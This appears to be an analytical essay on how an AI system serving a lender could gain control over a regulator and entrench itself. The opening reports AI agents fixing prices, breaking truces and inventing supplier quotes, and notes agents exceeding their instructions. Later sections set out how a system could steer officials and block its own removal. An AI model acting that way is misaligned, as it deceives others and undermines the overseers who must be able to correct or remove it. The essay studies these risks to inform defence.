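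In a contest reported in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 broke 11 truces, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 also invented quotes from competing suppliers. At one point it recognised that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but it later proposed similar arrangements.

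These agents didn't need thousands of attempts to discover that cartels are profitable, because they could draw on what language models learn about business in training. That training also covers lobbying, so the lack of repeated feedback about rate caps may protect the regulator less against these agents than against a simple recommender.

Simulated vending machines are still weak evidence about real firms, because an agent may treat the simulation as a game in which nobody gets hurt. Andon Labs also runs real machines, but its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists only seven, with total sales of just over $14,000. Agents have also exceeded their instructions outside simulations. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed such incidents on real computer systems.

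**None of these tests has shown an agent turning to politics without being asked.** El and Zou assigned the election task, and users raised the political subjects in Williams's study. Nay told his lobbying model what the company wanted. The vending agents deceived and pressured other businesses, but the reports describe no attempt to influence a law or an official.

That absence is only mildly reassuring, because the vending agents had little to gain from political influence. In the earlier lobbying calculation, even the cheapest campaign was worthwhile only if a rule threatened at least $12.5 million of profit. A vending agent with a few thousand dollars would lose money by hiring a lobbyist.

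Researchers could test this by putting an agent in charge of a simulated lender, telling it to maximise profit, and having it answer a regulator's routine requests for information. The agent would come across the proposed cap in its ordinary reading. In 100 runs the cap would hurt the lender, and in another 100 the lender would be exempt. If the agent slanted its answers in 40 of the first 100 runs and only 5 of the others, the profit objective would be the likely cause. If it slanted them in about 5 runs of each set, there would be good reason to worry less about unprompted lobbying, at least by that model.

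#### Written rules

Developers can also give their models written rules, such as the one in Claude's constitution against helping to concentrate power. These experiments did not test that rule, but they suggest that models can break general rules when they have a target to meet. El and Zou's models made more false claims after training despite instructions to stay truthful, and Opus 5 continued even after identifying the law that stood in its way.

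Lobbying is also harder to judge than price-fixing, because it is legal and companies do it every day. If the lender's system leaves one figure that hurts its case out of a letter about a disclosure form, that is hard to call an illegitimate concentration of power. A rule strict enough to forbid the omission might also stop the lender from making a fair complaint.

Narrower rules would be easier to follow and to check. The lender could forbid its system to discuss pending regulations with officials unless a manager asks it to, and require every briefing to state how much money the lender has at stake. These two rules would cover the letters but not the payment reminders, so the lender could add a third against mentioning the government in messages to customers. In the experiments on delegated cheating described earlier, specific prohibitions reduced the cheating but rarely eliminated it.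 A system selected for messages that borrowers respond to might start blaming their fees on "new paperwork" instead, much as the booking assistant found a subtler way to keep its users happy once it could no longer learn to lie.

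## How influence over people becomes control over an institution

Changing borrowers' minds doesn't by itself stop an interest-rate cap. The regulator's board votes on the cap, following a set procedure and using papers that its staff prepare, and most borrowers never hear about the meeting. To turn influence over people into influence over the decision, the lender's system could use four channels:

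- changing what voters or members want, so that the institution follows them
- changing what pays for the organisation, in money, attention or traffic, so that it adapts to keep its income
- filling the institution's procedures with comments, evidence and lobbying
- supplying the tool with which the institution decides.

There are real cases of each channel. In most of them, people chose the aim and the software was much simpler than the lender's, so they are better evidence about how institutions yield to influence than about what an AI would do unprompted.

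### The arithmetic of an election

Suppose 10% of voters talk to a persuasive system before a two-candidate election, and 3% of those switch to the candidate it promotes. That is 0.3% of all voters, and because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and adds one to the other, the margin changes by 0.6 percentage points. If a million voters had been evenly split, 3,000 would switch and the result would be 503,000 to 497,000.

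*change in margin = 2 × share of voters reached × net share who switch*

The word "net" matters. If 3% switch towards the system's candidate and 2% react against it, the margin moves by only 0.2 points.

A change of 0.6 points would decide only a very close election. The size of the change also depends heavily on how many people the system reaches. At the 1.7% reply rate of the text-message campaign described earlier, the same 3% switching rate would move the margin by about 0.1 points. But about 25% of eligible American voters have asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote, according to an estimate in *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post in October 2026. If all those chatbots favoured the same candidate and 3% of their users switched, the margin would move by 1.5 points. The 3% is an assumption,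 and some of those voters might switch back before election day.

On a small committee, one person's vote can decide the outcome. Suppose three of the regulator's seven board members favour the cap, three oppose it, and the chair has a 60% chance of voting for it. A system that lowers that chance to 50% makes the cap 10 percentage points less likely. A good model of a person would therefore be far more useful here than in an election, if the system could build one.

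Winning nearly all the board votes that mattered to the lender would not give the system control. If it had a 95% chance of winning each vote, it would still lose at least one of ten independent votes about 40% of the time, and the lost vote could be the one on the cap. If its chance were 50%, it would win all ten about once in a thousand tries.

### Candidates who write for chatbots

Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running for Missouri's state legislature in 2026, found that chatbots had little information about him. When someone asked a chatbot whom to support in his primary, it recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, because of her focus on small businesses. Lloyd also cared about small businesses, so he published questions and answers about himself on his campaign website. The chatbot's answers then favoured Lloyd, according to The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots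 say about them* (2026).

This works because chatbots now search the web for current events, so a new page can quickly change an answer. Caucus AI, a company that studies what chatbots tell voters, found that new text on Wikipedia appeared in a chatbot's answer after about 12 minutes.

Some consultants want to go further. The Reuters report describes a consulting firm's presentation for Mike Minogue, the Republican challenger to the governor of Massachusetts. It proposed hundreds of policy pages written for AI, paid placements on websites that chatbots already cite, and posts on Reddit. The firm would track the chatbots' answers and keep changing the material until the answers matched Minogue's platform. Reuters doesn't establish that his campaign accepted the offer.

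Here the aim belonged to the candidates and their consultants, who were trying to influence the chatbots. The candidates didn't use models of people, because someone who edits a web page doesn't know which voters will ask about it.

The method probably works best when chatbots can find little else to read on a subject. According to Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), chatbots were telling voters that a seat on the board of the Denver area's transit district wasn't a real office, so a candidate had to create profiles for himself and his opponents on the election website Ballotpedia. In October, Google's and Microsoft's chatbots repeated a false accusation against James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, the morning after a Russia-linked group posted it in a video. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* notes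 that such mistakes are most likely before anyone has published a rebuttal, and that the group may not have been aiming at chatbots. A lender could take advantage of a similar lack of sources. Few people write about the wording of a disclosure form, so the lender's own pages might be most of what a borrower's assistant finds.

None of this amounts to control over an election. Lakins can edit her website too, and nobody has shown that the different answers affected any votes. Beth Simone Noveck, who studies AI and democracy at Northeastern University, told The New York Times that chatbots are too unpredictable for anyone to control the process easily.

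### What Facebook rewarded

Candidates who rewrite their websites for chatbots are adapting to the software through which they reach the public. Political parties had already adapted to Facebook on a larger scale.

In January 2018, Facebook changed how it ranked posts in its News Feed, where users spent most of their time. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he wanted more interaction between friends and family and less passive viewing. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz of The Wall Street Journal reported from internal documents that the company also had a commercial reason. Comments, likes and reshares had been falling, and staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook.

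The new measure was called "meaningful social interactions". Under an internal point system, a like was worth one point. An emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment or reshare was worth 30. Multipliers then depended on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

For example, without the multipliers, a party's post about its transport plan would score 700 points if it got 400 likes and 10 significant comments. An attack on an opponent by the same party might get 100 likes, 60 angry reactions and 40 significant comments, many of them from people arguing with one another. It would score 1,600 points, despite getting less than half as many responses.

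Facebook had to predict how individual users would react to posts. Its formula assessed at least 10,000 data points each time it chose what to show, according to The Washington Post, and gave heavy weight to the probability that a post would get a like, emoji or comment. So Facebook had a model of each user, though a narrow one. It didn't need a model of any politician, because party staff could see which posts did well and write more like them.

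In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported what political parties in Europe had told them. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried not to rely on these attacks, but "you use what works". Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

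That last report matters most, because a party's positions are much closer to a decision about law than its tone is. It is also the weakest evidence, because the documents that Hagey and Horwitz describe don't name the parties, and politicians who dislike their own campaigns have a reason to blame Facebook.

News publishers faced direct financial pressure. BuzzFeed lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, and Topix, a site known for local forums, lost 53%. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One of BuzzFeed's successes under the new ranking was a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race.

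Nobody at Facebook appears to have wanted angrier political parties, which makes this the clearest real example of side-effect influence. But once staff had reported the problem, the effect was no longer entirely unintended. In spring 2020, Facebook removed the boost it had given to civic and health posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. Staff proposed extending this change to other topics. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but not to launching it if it reduced interaction by much. The company did gradually reduce the weight of an angry reaction from five points to zero.

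### Did the ranking change the parties?

Researchers outside Facebook have looked for the same pattern in parties' posts. One team coded 14,293 posts by parties in 12 European countries from the two weeks before the 2014 and 2019 European Parliament elections.

| Share of party posts containing | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals to negative emotions | 4.7% | 8% |
| Attacks on opponents | 5% | 7% |
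| Dramatised language | 4.7% | 6% |
| Populist content | 4% | 6% |

The increase fits the parties' complaints, but it doesn't prove that the ranking caused it. Much else happened in Europe between the two elections, including the refugee crisis of 2015 and the growth of far-right parties. All the parties were on Facebook, so the researchers had no comparison group unaffected by the change. Posts that appealed to negative emotions already drew more shares in 2014, well before the new ranking.

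In *Patterns of Negative Campaigning during the 2019 European Election*, Baranowski, Kruschinski and colleagues found that most party posts were positive or neutral, but that users shared the negative ones more. They concluded that users and algorithms did more than the parties to make the campaign negative. A voter could therefore see a much more negative campaign than the parties had written.

A study of local parties in the United States allowed a better comparison because it covered both Facebook and Twitter from 2016 to 2021. By autumn 2018, engagement with local Republican parties had risen sharply on Facebook but not on Twitter, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. The researchers thought Facebook's new ranking might have doubled shares of Republican posts relative to Democratic ones in the first half of 2019,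 although Democrats posted more.

The comparison with Twitter makes a general surge of interest in Republicans a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out some other change specific to Facebook, such as a change in who used it. Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, said they couldn't identify the cause without access to the algorithm. Meta, Facebook's parent company, said it was implausible that the new ranking was the cause, because it had reduced the amount of public content in people's feeds. The study measured how users responded, not what parties decided to say or support.

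Poland provides some evidence against the simplest version of the story. An analysis by Dominik Batorski, whose company studies social media, found that negative posts seemed to spread more after 2018. But of the two main parties, Civic Platform had already turned negative in 2015, when it lost power, and Law and Justice became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski examined only the parties' official pages, so he could have missed harsher campaigning elsewhere.

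Facebook did not control these parties. Law and Justice could apparently adopt a friendlier tone, at least on its main page, and European lawmakers responded to the complaints with proposals to make Facebook more transparent. Facebook's ranking would have come closer to control if it had prevented parties from supporting rules that cost the company money. The documents contain no sign of that, and an angrier public debate seems to have brought Facebook more political trouble.

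### Filling the procedures

A company can also leave voters and parties alone and flood the process through which an institution hears from the public.

In 2015, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed capping the number of Uber drivers. Uber added to its app a "De Blasio's Uber" feature that showed long waits or no cars and directed riders to a petition against the cap, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber mobilizes customers to channel its message* (2015). Uber also offered riders free trips to a rally at City Hall. The mayor and the City Council received 17,000 emails against the plan, according to the Benton Institute's *The Uber-ization of Activism*.

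The city dropped the cap and agreed to study the effects of ride services for four months, as Banjo reported for Quartz. Officials said that a cap remained possible, according to The Daily Beast (2015), and New York did limit new ride-hailing licences in 2018, so Uber had won a three-year delay. The aim was its managers' own, and they needed to know little about their riders beyond their city. The riders also had their own reason to object, since they wanted rides, whereas borrowers might be harder to recruit to defend high interest rates.

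Uber used slightly more information in Portland, Oregon. Before the city allowed it to carry passengers, the company operated as a delivery service and gave away ice cream, then used the delivery records to recruit the recipients as lobbyists.

The campaign against Southern California's fees on gas appliances, described earlier, relied on similar knowledge. The two men who ran it explained their method in *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored article in Campaigns & Elections. Some members of the air quality agency's board also hold elected county office, so the software company CiviClick looked for voters in the board members' constituencies. It contacted more than half a million people and generated over 20,000 messages, or roughly one for every 25 people contacted. When the agency amended the rules halfway through, the campaign started again and got three times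 as many messages as before. Both men were advertising their services, so they had reason to exaggerate how well this worked.

Knowing where people live is much less than having a person model. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, one email thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. CiviClick's chief executive has denied using AI in this campaign, although the company offers AI that personalises messages. If he is right, the case shows that the procedure was vulnerable even without AI.

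Government Technology reports that about 250 people attended the board's meeting in person or online, so there were about 80 emails for every attendee. The board only sent the proposals back to a committee, which could revive them, so a consultant's campaign had won at most one vote.

The number of comments doesn't have to be this large. At the Bay Area's air agency, staff recommended a one-year delay to a rule against gas water heaters after dozens of comments raised concerns about its cost. It later emerged that a software company that uses AI had sent at least 85 of the comments (Green, 2026, *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*). The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. Chevron gave the council about $150,000 during the same quarter, but the council didn't answer questions about how it used the money. As in Southern California, people, rather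 than an AI system, wanted the result, and there is no evidence that anyone modelled individual officials.

An institution that suspects a flood can examine it. In 2026, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, analysed all 17,419 comments on an air quality permit for Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments*, reports three suspicious patterns:

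- Between 10,000 and 10,600 comments contained the same letter supporting the project.
- About 4,700 comments, most of them opposed, came from just 17 internet addresses.
- One computer sent 22 comments in the names of officials, local governments and organisations. Several of the officials said they had not authorised them.

The first two groups make up about 85% of all the comments. Torrez did not say who was responsible or claim that AI had written any of them. Some of the comments may be from real people who used a form. He asked the state's environment department to set the flagged comments aside until someone could verify them, and to consider reopening the comment period if nobody could.

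These checks protect an agency from objections that falsely appear to come from many people, but not from a large number of accurate objections that the lender's system files under the lender's own name.

### Supplying the tool that decides

Officials applying a rule to a company need a way to find out what the company is doing. If the company provides the means, it can influence a decision without changing anyone's opinion of the rule.

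When Uber began operating in Portland without permission in December 2014, city inspectors tried to order rides so they could enforce the law. Uber used a program called Greyball to identify them. According to Fortune (2017), the program could ignore or cancel requests made near enforcement agencies or from accounts whose credit cards seemed to belong to government workers, and could show these users no available cars. In Portland it blocked 17 accounts, 16 of which belonged to government officials.

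Of these cases, Greyball depended most on knowing who a particular person was. Its person model was very crude and had to predict only whether a customer was likely to be an inspector. The aim came from Uber's managers, although the City of Portland reported that Uber said the program also protected drivers from people who wanted to harm them.

Greyball denied only 29 requests in two weeks, 26 of them from one account, according to the Portland Mercury. It also failed to give Uber control over the city. Uber soon stopped operating there and returned in April 2015 under an agreement, after which it doesn't appear to have used Greyball in Portland. But for more than two years, officials did not know why they had been unable to get a ride. The city investigated only after The New York Times revealed the program in March 2017, as the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report*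 (2017) explains.

In 2016, Portland's city auditors found that the transportation bureau also had not verified the ride data that companies reported to it. Officials said they trusted the data. The auditors reported that the city couldn't tell whether the figures were accurate, but did not report that they were false. The lender's regulator would be in the same position once it took lending figures directly from the lender's system.

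#### How Meta prepared for regulators' searches

Meta's handling of scam advertisements is the closest real match to that part of the lender's story. In 2024, Japanese regulators were angry about scams on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. Reuters (2025) obtained internal documents in which staff estimated that verification worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%. Meta's revenue in 2024 was $164.5 billion, so a 4.8% reduction would be almost $8 billion.

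Meta's staff noticed that the regulators were judging the company by searching its Ad Library, a public database of advertisements. The staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scams. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the suspicious advertisements from the library and from Meta's platforms. By the end, they had gone four days without finding any. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent advertisements were decreasing, and Japan did not require verification.

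This could mislead a regulator. Suppose a platform carries a million advertisements, 50,000 of them are scams, and the regulator's usual searches find 100 of these. If the company deletes those 100, the same searches find none, but the share of scams on the platform falls only from 5% to 4.99%.

Meta says that the work was not misleading, because it removed real scams from its platforms, and that fewer scams in the library mean fewer scams overall. Every advertisement it deleted was indeed a real scam removed. But the documents also describe an aim of making problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists", which is hard to reconcile with an ordinary clean-up. It is unclear how much the searches affected Japan's decision, because the ministry declined to comment.

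People at Meta planned all this to protect revenue. They modelled the institution's habits and did not need to understand any individual official. Staff later built a large list of keywords for each country, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". An AI system could maintain such a list with little effort and update it whenever regulators changed their searches.

Meta's staff helped financial regulators in Hong Kong draft a voluntary anti-scam charter. A Meta lobbyist wrote that the final wording required nothing new of the company and that the regulators had shown "huge appreciation". The regulators told Reuters that the agencies involved had no power to require verification anyway, so Meta may have claimed too much credit.

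Meta's influence over regulators reached its limit in Taiwan. Regulators there first gave the company more time to verify financial advertisers. Unsatisfied with the results, they then demanded verification of all advertisers, with a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, and the company complied. Taiwan had regained control of its own market, but Meta's algorithms showed the blocked advertisers' advertisements more often in other countries, where Taiwan had no control over Meta's business.

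Taiwan also built its own AI system to scan Meta's advertisements and set up a website where citizens could report fraud, so it no longer had to rely on Meta's own ad library to judge the company. The lender's regulator gave up that kind of independence when it decided not to hire six analysts.

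## What would make such control hard to reverse

Suppose the legislature discovers that the lender's system has controlled the regulator for several years, and orders the lender to switch it off. The letters and reminders stop that evening. But borrowers still believe what they have read, the regulator still has too few analysts, and the rules the system helped shape are still in force. *Lock-in* means a situation that persists because people have lost the means to change it, or because changing it would now do too much damage. The lender's system could cause lock-in in several ways, some much better supported by evidence than others.

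### People who stay changed

In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts they didn't follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people completed the experiment.

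About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed, and the rest the algorithmic one. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of turning the algorithm on for people who hadn't been using it and turning it off for people who had.

| | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 pp | +0.9 pp |
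| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 pp | −1.0 pp |
| Doesn't have a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 pp | −0.8 pp |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 pp | +0.2 pp |

All the changes in the first column are statistically significant, while those in the second could easily be due to chance. Turning the algorithm on moved some opinions in a conservative direction, but turning it off did not move them back.

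The accounts that people followed may explain much of this. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservatives and political activists, and less than half as many by news organisations. People who had just switched to it began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then appear whichever feed they used. The share of posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds became 9 percentage points higher than in those of people who had never switched. This comparison covers only a smaller group who let the researchers record their feeds.

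But the two columns describe different groups, not the same people with the algorithm turned on and then off. People who choose a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm. Adjusting for age, education and other known differences didn't change the result, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out differences in personality. A better test would be to give one group the algorithm for seven weeks, take it away for another seven, and see which opinions remained.

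Party identification didn't change in either direction, and neither did the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one. Opinions seem to have changed mostly among Republicans and independents. The algorithm therefore changed what some people thought about current issues without changing their political loyalties. An interest-rate cap is also a current issue, so the lender wouldn't need to change anyone's party.

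#### Why Meta's experiment found nothing

An earlier experiment had suggested that feed algorithms have little political effect. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithm to a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, according to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). Yet the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes.

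The X experiment suggests another explanation for that result. Meta's experiment only turned the algorithm off, for people who might already have spent years following accounts it recommended. If the algorithm's effects last after it is switched off, the experiment would find no change in opinions even if the algorithm had once changed many. This doesn't prove that Facebook's algorithm had changed anyone's views, since the two platforms differ and X was unusually political. But a null result from switching a system off is poor evidence that the system was harmless.

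Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, also considers the two results compatible. In *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026), he says the shift on X may be a by-product of ranking posts for engagement, which happened to favour conservative content in that setting. The influence would then be a side effect, like the effects of Facebook's 2018 change on political parties. Gauthier and colleagues add that the results may depend on what a platform's owner wants.

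Other ways of undoing a feed's influence look more promising. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who left Facebook altogether in 2018 became less polarised. A feed can also affect a debate in ways that surveys of individuals miss. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimated that a chronological feed would consistently make the debate as a whole less segregated. A company could also replace a harmful ranking with a better one. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a field experiment with 9,386 social media users, reports that new ranking methods reduced polarisation without reducing engagement on the platforms.

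The X result seems to conflict with the finding that most of the persuasion in conversations with AI wears off within months, possibly because a followed account keeps posting after a conversation would have ended. The lender's payment reminders would probably have a lasting effect only if they led borrowers to something that repeated the message, such as a website or a borrowers' group. A court could stop the reminders, but it couldn't easily order 100,000 borrowers to leave a group they had chosen to join.

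### Beliefs that return as evidence

Switching off the system might also fail to correct officials' beliefs, if they no longer know which of those beliefs came from it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI and its users could convince one another of something false. The AI learns what people believe and repeats it to them. They take its answer as independent confirmation and become more certain, and the AI then learns from their greater certainty, so both count the same evidence more than once.

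Their mathematical model has one AI and a number of users, all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. At the regulator, this could be the number of borrowers who would be unable to get a loan under the cap. The users keep receiving new evidence of their own, which is imprecise but not biased. Each user gives the AI's belief a certain weight, and the AI gives a certain weight to each user's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as being as trustworthy as one's own. The group ends up confident in a false answer if

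*number of users × AI's weight on each user × each user's weight on the AI > 1.*

Suppose 30 analysts at the regulator consult the same system, and all the weights are only 0.2. The result is 30 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.2, so the analysts become certain of something false, even though each of them is quite cautious about the system. With 20 analysts, the result would be 0.8, and they would eventually find the right answer.

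The calculation assumes that the analysts never talk to one another and never realise that the system has been learning from them. Real analysts could check where a figure came from, and Qiu and colleagues accept that fact-checking works against the effect. They also point out that people tend to give less weight to each source as a group grows. The model is a good reason to keep records of where a regulator's figures come from, but it doesn't predict what any particular regulator will believe.

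Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which a language model played both a group of 100 people and an expert they consulted. The expert's opinions came entirely from the group. On all four questions, the group converged on an extreme view.

The evidence from real users is mixed. The researchers examined a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT. If a feedback loop was narrowing people's thinking, their messages about morality, politics and religion should have become less varied. Messages from GPT-4 users did become less varied, but those from GPT-3.5 users became more varied. On the main measure, variety also turned downward each time a new version of a model arrived. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

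Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A narrower range of topics is also much less serious than a false belief that nobody can correct. If the lender's system did create such a loop, though, the regulator's archive would be less useful for recovery, because the old reports would contain the system's claims under trusted officials' names.

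### The rising cost of leaving

An institution may know that an AI system is harming it and still decide to keep it. Suppose the lender's system does the regulator $12 million of harm a year, and the regulator plans three years ahead. Dropping the system would save it $36 million over that period. But doing so would cost $10 million, plus $8 million for each year the regulator has used the system, because each year more staff leave and more of its work relies on the system's data.

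| Year of use | Cost of leaving | Harm avoided over three years | Does leaving pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $18 million | $36 million | Yes |
| 2 | $26 million | $36 million | Yes |
| 3 | $34 million | $36 million | Yes |
| 4 | $42 million | $36 million | No |

A regulator that discovered the problem in the fourth year instead of the third would choose to tolerate it, even though the system had become no more harmful, and that choice would become easier to defend every year. Such a delay could easily happen if the system earned the regulator's trust in its first few years.

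A longer planning period helps a little. If the regulator looked four years ahead, leaving would save $48 million. That would exceed the cost of leaving in year 4 but not in year 5, when the cost reaches $50 million. Keeping a few analysts and an independent copy of the data could help more. If this halved the yearly increase in the cost of leaving to $4 million, leaving would be worthwhile until the end of year 6. But the regulator would have to fund the analysts during years when they seemed to have nothing to do, and a finance ministry looking for savings would probably try to cut them first.

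In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect something similar across whole economies. They argue that as AI takes over more complicated work, people will lose the skills they would need to take it back. They compare this dependence to a country's reliance on its power grid, which it can't shut off without enormous harm. They offer no measurements, so their argument doesn't establish how fast the harm from removing AI would grow, or whether it would ever exceed the harm from leaving AI in control.

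#### The Pentagon and Claude

In a real example from 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted to keep limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In early March, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. President Trump gave the military six months to phase out Claude, which was already widely used on its systems, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

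Replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to begin moving away from the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, Bloomberg Government reported in *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Some users were stalling, and others were preparing to return to Claude once the dispute ended, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). A contractor told the newspaper that the department's IT staff hated the order to drop Claude because "they had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI".

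None of these reports suggests that Claude did anything to prevent its removal. Its users thought it was better than the alternatives. If a popular tool can make officials reluctant to obey an order from the head of their department, the lender's system might stay in place without planning to. However, the department's leaders did give the order while Claude was supporting military operations, so their dependence on it did not stop them from deciding against its maker.

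Competition between AI companies also makes it easier to leave a supplier. A regulator that distrusts the lender's system might have another company's AI rebuild its database within weeks. This would restore the regulator's choice of supplier, but its staff might be no better at judging whether the new system's figures were right.

#### When nobody can leave alone

Even an organisation that could stop relying on AI may have to wait for its rivals to stop too. Hendrycks and colleagues share Eisenpress's view that competition forces companies to rely on AI, and argue that armed forces face the same pressure.

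Suppose ten lenders each have an AI system that lobbies for them. Each system earns its own lender $5 million a year but costs every other lender $1 million, partly because they have to respond to it. A lender that stops alone gives up $5 million and still loses $9 million because of the other nine systems. If all ten stop, each gives up $5 million but avoids losing $9 million, so each is $4 million better off. The managers of every lender could therefore want all ten to stop and still have good reason to continue themselves.

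A rule that applied to all ten lenders at once would solve this, and a regulator would normally make it. But in the lender's story, the regulator is the institution that has lost control. The legislature or a court would have to act instead, before it too came to rely on the same systems.

### Blocking a reversal

In the earlier calculation, seven independent checks had a 92% chance of stopping the lender's system, because only one had to succeed. The odds are worse once the system is established, because reversing it may require several bodies to agree.

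An AI system could make its removal much less likely by modestly influencing each step of the process. Suppose the regulator's staff must propose removing the system, the director must support the proposal, the board must approve it, the legislature must fund it and a court must uphold it. If each step has an 80% chance of success, the whole attempt has a 33% chance. If the system can lower each chance to 70%, the whole attempt has a 17% chance, about half as high.

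A person model could help the system choose where to apply that influence. It might predict which official was about to propose an inquiry and send that official a reassuring report first. No experiment has tested this, and the poor results in predicting when people will change their minds suggest it would often fail. Predicting an institution's routine is easier, as Uber showed with Portland's inspectors and Meta with regulators' searches. A regulator could make itself harder to predict with little effort by varying its searches, choosing some inspections at random, and discussing any plans to stop using the system where the system can't read them.

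Reformers can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 17% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is about 60%. Control that depends on defeating every attempt would probably be temporary, unless the system could reduce the number of attempts. Suppose it persuades the board to adopt a rule that allows the regulator to reconsider a cap only once every ten years. The rule sounds reasonable because businesses like stability, but five attempts would take half a century. The rule would also stay in force after the lender had deleted the system.

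The English East India Company shows how long it can take to remove a profit-seeking organisation that has come to govern. Merchants founded it in 1600 to trade with Asia. In 1765, after a series of military victories, it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and it went on to rule much of India. Parliament first passed a law to regulate it in 1773, ended most of its Indian trade monopoly in 1813 and stopped its trading in 1833. The company kept governing for 85 years after that first law, until the Crown took over in 1858 after a major rebellion. Its wealth, its friends in Parliament and its experienced administrators made it difficult to replace. The comparison with AI has limits, because the company had an army, its directors and officers could see that they were acquiring territory, and a letter between London and Calcutta took months. Removing the company also didn't return power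 to Indians, who remained under British rule.

Human organisations change as their members retire and die. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove this source of change. An institution could store an exact description of its goals in many places, correct any copying errors, and have AI systems carry out those goals indefinitely. If one system began to interpret the goals differently, the others could compare it with an earlier copy and restore it. The paper concludes that such an institution could keep the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps much longer.

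They describe what would be technically possible and don't claim that it will happen. Their institution would need AI at least as capable as people at nearly all work, AI that reliably pursues the goals it is given, and enough power that no outsider could overthrow it. The lender's system has no such power, because the state can fine the lender, cancel its licence or seize its computers. Their argument still identifies one way software differs from a human lobbyist, who may develop doubts after ten years in the job. An instruction to raise profit will stay in the system's settings until somebody changes it.

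### Powers that governments have used

In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly a state can force a company to withdraw an AI model. On June 12, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company disabled both models for all customers. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

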